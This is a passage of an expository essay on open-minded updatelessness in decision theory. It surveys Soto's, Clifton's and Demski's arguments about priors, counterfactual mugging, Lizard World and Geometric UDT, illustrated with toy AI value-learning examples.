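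Macé and colleagues interpreted this as a problem about logical priors and illustrated it with a version of counterfactual mugging in which a mathematical claim replaces the coin. Using the earlier sums, the stranger asks for $100 if the claim is true. If it is false, she pays $1,000 to an agent that would have handed over the $100. Suppose the agent first hears of the claim when it sees a proof of it. An open-minded agent has to ask what probability, q, it should have given the claim if it had thought of the claim at time 0. Paying is the better policy if 1,000 × (1 − q) exceeds 100q, that is, if q is below 10/11, or about 0.91.

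It is hard to say what q should be. Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, which would mean never paying when the claim is true. An agent that hadn't yet found the proof might reasonably have given the claim a probability of 1/2, which favors paying. If the claim resembled others that had turned out to be true, the agent might instead have given it 0.95, which favors refusing. The authors conceded that nobody knows how to assign such priors, but they considered this a problem for every decision theory that relies on logical priors, not for open-mindedness in particular.

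That is fair as a comparison between theories, but it leaves bargaining agents without guidance where they most need it, because much of what they learn about one another comes from working out what the other side will do. Kokotajlo still found it plausible that being updateless about observations would help somewhat, and that an EA-OMU agent would do better than one that simply reacts to whatever it learns.

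### Learning and holding firm

In February 2024, Martín Soto argued that all these difficulties come from a general trade-off. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can respond better to its situation, but an opponent that anticipates the response may be able to exploit it. For example, an updateful Alice never crashes, but the predictor wins by daring. If Alice always dares, the predictor can't exploit her this way, but she may crash.

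Soto argued that learning everything and then deciding which information to use only moves the problem to that decision. Opponents can influence the decision if the agent bases it on everything it has learned, but otherwise the agent has committed itself in advance without the benefit of the information. An agent could avoid this dilemma if it knew exactly where a fact would help and where it would hurt, since it could resolve to use the fact only where it would help. Agents rarely know this much, especially about possibilities they haven't thought of.

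Soto concluded that no rule for deciding which information is safe to act on works for every agent, whatever its prior. On this view, an agent using open-minded updatelessness still faces the trade-off. It chooses among partial commitments, which leave it free to respond to some discoveries and not others, based on what it currently believes about its opponents. Soto acknowledged that others hoped for more from the idea, and Demski defended a more ambitious version later in 2024.

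A commenter under Soto's essay proposed that agents should act on everything they work out by reasoning but stay updateless about what they observe. They would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, but they would lose in cases like the mathematical version of counterfactual mugging. Soto doubted, as Kokotajlo had, that the two kinds of information can be sharply separated. Even if they could, some agents might still refuse to act on certain conclusions to gain an advantage over agents that act on them.

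Clifton replied to Soto's description of open-mindedness in a comment collected in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*. He distinguished two cases. In the first, the agent knows of specific reasons why staying open-minded could be harmful, such as opponents that would punish it. If those reasons carry enough weight, EA-OMU itself recommends that the agent stop revising, so they don't count against EA-OMU as a standard of choice. If the agent knows of no such reasons, Clifton thought it would be arbitrary to believe that staying open-minded does more harm than good, and reasonable to stay open-minded.

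The first half of this reply is compatible with Soto's claim, since the agent's current beliefs still determine how open-minded it should remain. The second half is less secure in a commitment race, because an agent may know that opponents often profit by manipulating awareness without knowing how the next one will do it. This knowledge is a general reason for caution, and Clifton's two cases don't settle how much weight to give it.

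Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that Soto's essay misdescribes updatelessness by picturing an agent that is afraid to learn. An updateless agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so information shouldn't harm it unless an opponent punishes it merely for having learned something. Yudkowsky thought that such an opponent would lose by doing so.

Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn freely and admitted to having caricatured them as scared. Soto replied that the trade-off is about whether an agent lets its actions depend on what it learns. The agent has to decide this from its prior, and agents with different priors may decide in incompatible ways, just as agents with different ideas of fairness may make incompatible demands.

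Soto also didn't expect greater intelligence to solve the problem automatically. Making a Go program more powerful helps it beat humans, but not copies of itself. Similarly, as agents get better at finding ways to cooperate, they also get better at finding ways to take a little more than their share.

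## Abram Demski's version: agents that must learn which prior is right

Macé and colleagues worried about priors that leave something out. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024) starts from the opposite worry, that a prior can include so much that worlds the agent has good evidence against still govern what it does. Demski is concerned with UDT in particular because a UDT agent always chooses by the probabilities it started with.

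### Lizard World

An agent needs a broad prior to learn, since evidence can't raise the probability of something that starts at zero. The usual example is Solomonoff's prior, which gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, including many bizarre ones. An updateful agent can mostly ignore the bizarre worlds once its observations count against them, but a UDT agent can't.

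Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50 per cent chance to Earth and a 50 per cent chance to Lizard World, where the inhabitants value updateful behavior for its own sake. The lizards reward any agent whose whole policy, including its plans for Earth, is what an updateful theory would recommend. The agent is in fact on Earth and faces a counterfactual mugging. With the sums used earlier, a policy of paying is worth $450 on Earth and nothing in Lizard World. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $450, the agent refuses to pay, even if it is certain that it is on Earth, because the calculation uses only the prior.

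The example uses even odds only for simplicity. If Lizard World had a prior probability of one in a million, a reward of about $450 million would have the same effect.

Demski points out that the common claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging assumes the agent's prior matches the story and contains nothing else that bears on the choice. A realistic agent has lived for a while and has gathered evidence that it faces this problem. If its prior is broad, something else in that prior would probably sway it.

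One commenter asked why this was a special problem for UDT, since an ordinary Bayesian might also give a high prior to a god who never intervenes but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski agreed that updateful agents have this problem but thought they could handle it better. Evidence can lower the god's probability, and a designer can correct the agent's value estimates through feedback. Neither remedy changes the prior weight of Lizard World, which is all that a UDT agent uses. A preference for simple hypotheses might not help much either, since Lizard World needn't be especially complicated.

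Another commenter suggested that Lizard Worlds may cancel out, because for every world that rewards some behavior there might be another that punishes it. UDT would then go wrong only if one kind outweighed the other. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. Demski's revised claim was that a UDT agent with a broad prior will probably often be influenced more by such alternatives than by what it knows of its own world. When the rewards are very large, even a slight imbalance between the two kinds of world could have this effect.

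### The same coin, every week

Demski's other example is a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week forever. The stranger asks for $100, and the agent pays. A week later she asks again, and explains that she is still using the result of the first toss. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have given the agent $10,000 for each week in which it would have paid.

Under a UDT agent's prior, each weekly payment is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so the agent pays forever. By the hundredth week it has given away $10,000, even though it has known for almost two years that the outcome it is paying for did not happen. Demski expected readers to become uneasy at about this point, and more uneasy if the stranger used a binary digit of π instead of the coin.

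Some readers did not share Demski's intuition. One commenter thought UDT's behavior was fine, and another compared the case to a single mugging in which the stranger asks for a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already have the intuition, and came to prefer Lizard World as an argument.

The repeated mugging helps explain a rule Demski calls Eventual Learning. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior and Pₙ the probabilities it would have after updating on everything observed up to time n. At time t, the agent plans updatelessly from P_f(t), where f(t) may lag far behind t but must grow without limit. The agent can ignore any given fact for a long time, though not forever.

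For example, let f(t) be a tenth of t, rounded down, with time measured in weeks. The agent pays the weekly mugger for the first nine weeks, while it is planning from its original prior. In week 10 it starts planning from its week 1 beliefs, which include the result of the toss, and it stops paying. If the stranger tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying, because in week 100, for example, it would plan from its week 10 beliefs, which include the stranger's habits but not the result of the hundredth toss. Such an agent would also disregard Lizard World once it was planning from beliefs that included good evidence of being on Earth.

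A stricter condition, Learning-UDT, requires that for every n there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best according to Pₙ. This includes P₀, so the agent must eventually satisfy both its original prior and its later beliefs. That is possible only if the prior contains no lasting conflict of the kind that Lizard World creates. Demski left open whether anyone can construct a prior broad enough to learn from that still meets this condition.

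Demski used Eventual Learning mainly to show what UDT lacks, and did not claim that rationality requires it. A later reviewer of the essay agreed that an agent can't both learn and remain perfectly updateless. The reviewer preferred an agent that plans from its prior about physics but learns about logic, and expected this to yield something like Eventual Learning, but had not yet proved it.

### Uncertainty about one's own prior

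In the essay, an imaginary critic points out that UDT departs from what is best in the agent's actual situation only when the prior provides a good reason, and asks why an agent should learn to ignore good reasons. Demski answers that a reason found in the prior is not necessarily a good one. The critic replies that an agent has nothing better to trust, since its prior is, by its own judgment, the most accurate description of the world it can give.

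Demski responds with a thought experiment in which people know exactly what humans value and can build an AI that follows UDT with any prior they choose. The critic would give it the human prior. With a broader prior, the AI would make sacrifices for worlds that people don't believe in, and with a better-informed one, it might turn down bargains that they would endorse. But nobody can write down the human prior, so the AI would have to work it out by studying people.

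Suppose the designers have narrowed the human prior to two candidates, and the AI will be able to tell which is right. If the AI is updateless about this uncertainty too, it will choose a policy that is best under an even mixture of the two. The wrong candidate could be bad enough to make this policy catastrophic by the standards of the right one. The critic agrees that the AI should find out which candidate is right and act on it.

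Demski argues that people, like this AI, are still working out which prior they ought to use, so they should update on what they learn about this question even if they stay updateless about how a coin landed. The "correct" prior here is the one the agent would endorse as a standard, which may differ from the one it has. Demski was not sure that this draws the line between the two kinds of uncertainty in exactly the right place.

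An agent that follows EA-OMU revises its prior when it thinks of a new possibility. Demski's agent can also revise it after deciding that a familiar possibility, such as Lizard World, never deserved so much weight. Clifton commented that the original idea already allowed for revision through "philosophy", meaning reflection on the principles for setting priors. So Demski was developing a part of the idea that the 2023 post had left unfinished.

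The critic has two further replies. One is that ordinary learning is enough, because an agent that expects its later beliefs to be better can plan in advance for whatever they turn out to be, and treat them as evidence when they arrive. Demski doubts this is feasible, since the agent would have to represent every set of beliefs it might later hold, and those beliefs may be as large and detailed as its present ones.

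The other reply is that an agent that updates will want to modify itself to stop updating. In 2024 Demski answered that nobody had proved that UDT agents wouldn't modify themselves either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) then sketched the first such proofs. The simplest assumes that the agent chooses its whole policy at once and that the world responds only to its outward behavior, so rewriting its own code gains it nothing that it couldn't get by choosing to behave differently. But the proof compares policies using the agent's existing prior, so it doesn't show that the prior is worth keeping.

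Demski and colleagues say that a really bad prior should not interfere too much once better information arrives, and they show that UDT sometimes achieves this unaided. In their example, the coin has an unknown bias, and the stranger lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. She asks for $10 on heads and offers $100 on tails. If she bases her prediction on what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, an agent following UDT estimates the bias and pays only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If she averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, it should pay whatever it saw. UDT therefore uses the evidence unless the prior contains something that rewards ignoring it, and a broad prior is likely to contain many such things.

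### Soto's reply

Martín Soto had argued earlier in 2024 that every agent must trade the benefits of learning against those of not updating, and he told Demski that this trade-off remains. His reason was that which prior the agent endorses is a fact about the world, and another agent could punish it for updating on that fact as easily as on any other. Soto thought Demski still hoped to avoid a choice that no general theory can remove. He thought research should turn to the particular priors and environment that humans have, for instance by asking which ways of extracting information from people are safe.

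Demski was willing to assume that no such punishment occurs to prove clean results, as long as the resulting theory behaved fairly sensibly when the assumption failed. Demski also pointed out that an agent facing the same mugging many times can pay on some occasions and refuse on others, which gains part of the benefit of updatelessness without sacrificing too much in any one branch. Soto answered that the agent still has to choose one or the other in each decision. Demski didn't see this as a disagreement, since an agent can compromise across many decisions while still making a strict choice in each.

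Both points are correct, and Demski's is more modest. Mixing the two responses limits how much the agent can lose either way, but it gives the agent no way to tell which updates are safe.

### A bargain between branches

Demski used an idea from Scott Garrabrant and a researcher who writes as Diffractor to decide how often an agent should pay. They suggested treating the possibilities in a prior as parties to a negotiation. Ordinary UDT adds up a policy's value across possibilities, so if one payment is worthwhile, a thousand payments are worth a thousand times as much. Parties negotiating fairly might agree to only a few payments.

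In Demski's toy calculation, the stranger makes five offers and the agent starts with $500. Each time the agent accepts, it loses $100 in one branch and gains $10,000 in the other. Demski applies the Nash bargaining solution, assuming that both branches end up with nothing if they fail to agree, so the best policy maximizes the product of their final wealth.

| Offers accepted | Wealth in the branch that gains | Wealth in the branch that pays | Product |
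|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The product is highest when the agent accepts twice. Ordinary UDT would accept all five offers, because each adds $4,950 to the average.

This result depends heavily on what happens if the branches fail to agree. If they kept their $500 instead of losing everything, the branch that pays would have no reason to accept any offer. Demski acknowledged that this branch gains nothing from a counterfactual mugging, and asked readers to imagine the payments as part of some larger bargain. He meant the calculation only as an illustration, and left a proper version of bargaining-based UDT as an open problem.

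### Puppies, rainbows and nosy hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) offers a concrete proposal, which grew out of a challenge to the two-priors argument. A commenter imagined two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000, with a long computation revealing which is which. An AI that follows ordinary UDT would do the computation and open the right envelope, so the commenter asked why it should need to be updateful about anything.

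Demski illustrates his answer with an AI that must learn what humans value. Its designers know that humans value either puppies or rainbows, and they consider the two equally likely. The AI can tell which within seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. The wrong choice is worth nothing. Always making rainbows scores 50 on average, and always making puppies scores 45. If the AI finds out what humans value and makes that, it scores ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95 on average. An ordinary UDT agent chooses this last policy, so here it learns without any special provision for learning.

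The result changes if the hypotheses are "nosy", a term Demski credits to Diffractor. According to a nosy rainbow hypothesis, if humans value rainbows, it also matters how many rainbows the AI would have made in the world where humans value puppies. In Demski's example, each hypothesis gives the other world as much weight as its own.

| Policy | Score if humans value rainbows | Score if humans value puppies | Average |
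|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An AI using UDT now chooses to make rainbows whatever it observes. If humans value puppies, the AI learns this almost at once but still fills their universe with rainbows.

Demski argues that the value of one world could depend on events in another that isn't real, because a world can contain facts that reveal what happens in other worlds. Someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and mathematics presumably contains a description of both. A person who cares about what happens in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical system, already has nosy values. Lizard World has the same structure, except that what happens there depends on what the agent does elsewhere. Demski doesn't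 think designers should give all nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, because human values may really be nosy.

### Geometric UDT

The remedy is to let the hypotheses bargain, with an updateful policy as the fallback if they can't agree. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximizes the product of the gains over that fallback:

∏ᵢ [Uᵢ(π) − Uᵢ(π₀)]

Here π₀ is the updateful policy, which serves as the fallback, and Uᵢ is expected utility if hypothesis i is true. The bargain must exclude any policy that has lower expected utility than π₀ under any hypothesis. Otherwise, as a commenter noticed, two losses could multiply into a large positive number.

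In the nosy example, the updateful AI makes what humans value, so the fallback scores 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Always making rainbows would score 200 under the rainbow hypothesis but 0 under the puppy hypothesis, so the rule excludes that policy even though its average is higher.

With these figures, neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, so the AI can do no better than the fallback. Trade becomes possible if the worlds suit different products. Suppose rainbow-world could produce puppies worth 150 to the puppy hypothesis, and puppy-world could produce rainbows worth 150 to the rainbow hypothesis. Both hypotheses get 150 if each world makes what the other hypothesis values, a bargain that an updateful AI would miss. The product of their gains is then 50 × 60 = 3,000.

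The chosen policy is still one that UDT would recommend from some prior, though usually not from the agent's own. Demski calls the agent's own prior "honest" and the one implied by the bargain "fair". The post presents this as uncertainty about values, but Demski believes it applies equally to uncertainty about which prior is correct.

The rule doesn't clearly solve the original Lizard World, where the lizards reward updateful behavior. The updateful fallback already earns that reward, and paying the stranger on Earth would forfeit it. The rule therefore forbids paying, however improbable Lizard World is, unless the agent can compensate the lizards in some other way. The rule does better if the lizards instead reward some act that is pointless on Earth. An agent using the fallback ignores such lizards once it knows it is on Earth, and the bargain can't do worse than the fallback under the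 Earth hypothesis.

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* argued that the AI should always make rainbows. If both hypotheses are nosy, the commenter reasoned, it makes no difference which world the AI is in, so it should make whatever is cheaper to make. Demski agreed that this would follow if an even split between puppies and rainbows were the best description of what people want. But he said that if the split expresses uncertainty about their true values, always making rainbows risks an avoidable catastrophe. The commenter replied that the two cases don't differ when the hypotheses are nosy, since each hypothesis still implies that the AI should ignore which world it is in.

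According to Demski, the disagreement is about whether an agent should always maximize its explicit estimate of expected utility or instead take an action it knows to be better by its true values, whatever they are. Geometric UDT fits the second description when compared with an updateful AI, because it does no worse on any hypothesis. But if people value rainbows, always making rainbows scores 200 instead of 100, so the agent can't know that Geometric UDT is better than that policy. The case for Geometric UDT over ordinary UDT therefore rests on guaranteeing every hypothesis a minimum, which someone who cares only about the average has no reason to want.

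Demski raised another difficulty in the post. Suppose two hypotheses are exactly opposed, so that any gain under one is an equal loss under the other. Both gains are then zero under any permitted policy, which makes the whole product zero. The rule therefore can't distinguish the fallback from a policy that would be better under every other hypothesis. In the discussion, Demski confirmed that a single such pair is enough to cause this.

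If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy can do better than the fallback under some hypotheses without doing worse under others. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning, which tends to produce very broad sets of hypotheses. One suggestion was to bargain only among a "winning coalition", chosen so that it almost certainly includes human values. The post doesn't explain how to choose the coalition, and the designers would need to know a lot about human values before the AI had learned them.

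In May 2026 Demski edited the page on open-minded updatelessness on LessWrong, the forum that hosts these posts. The page describes the idea as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. This description covers both the 2023 proposal and Demski's own. The most recent post the page lists is *Geometric UDT*.
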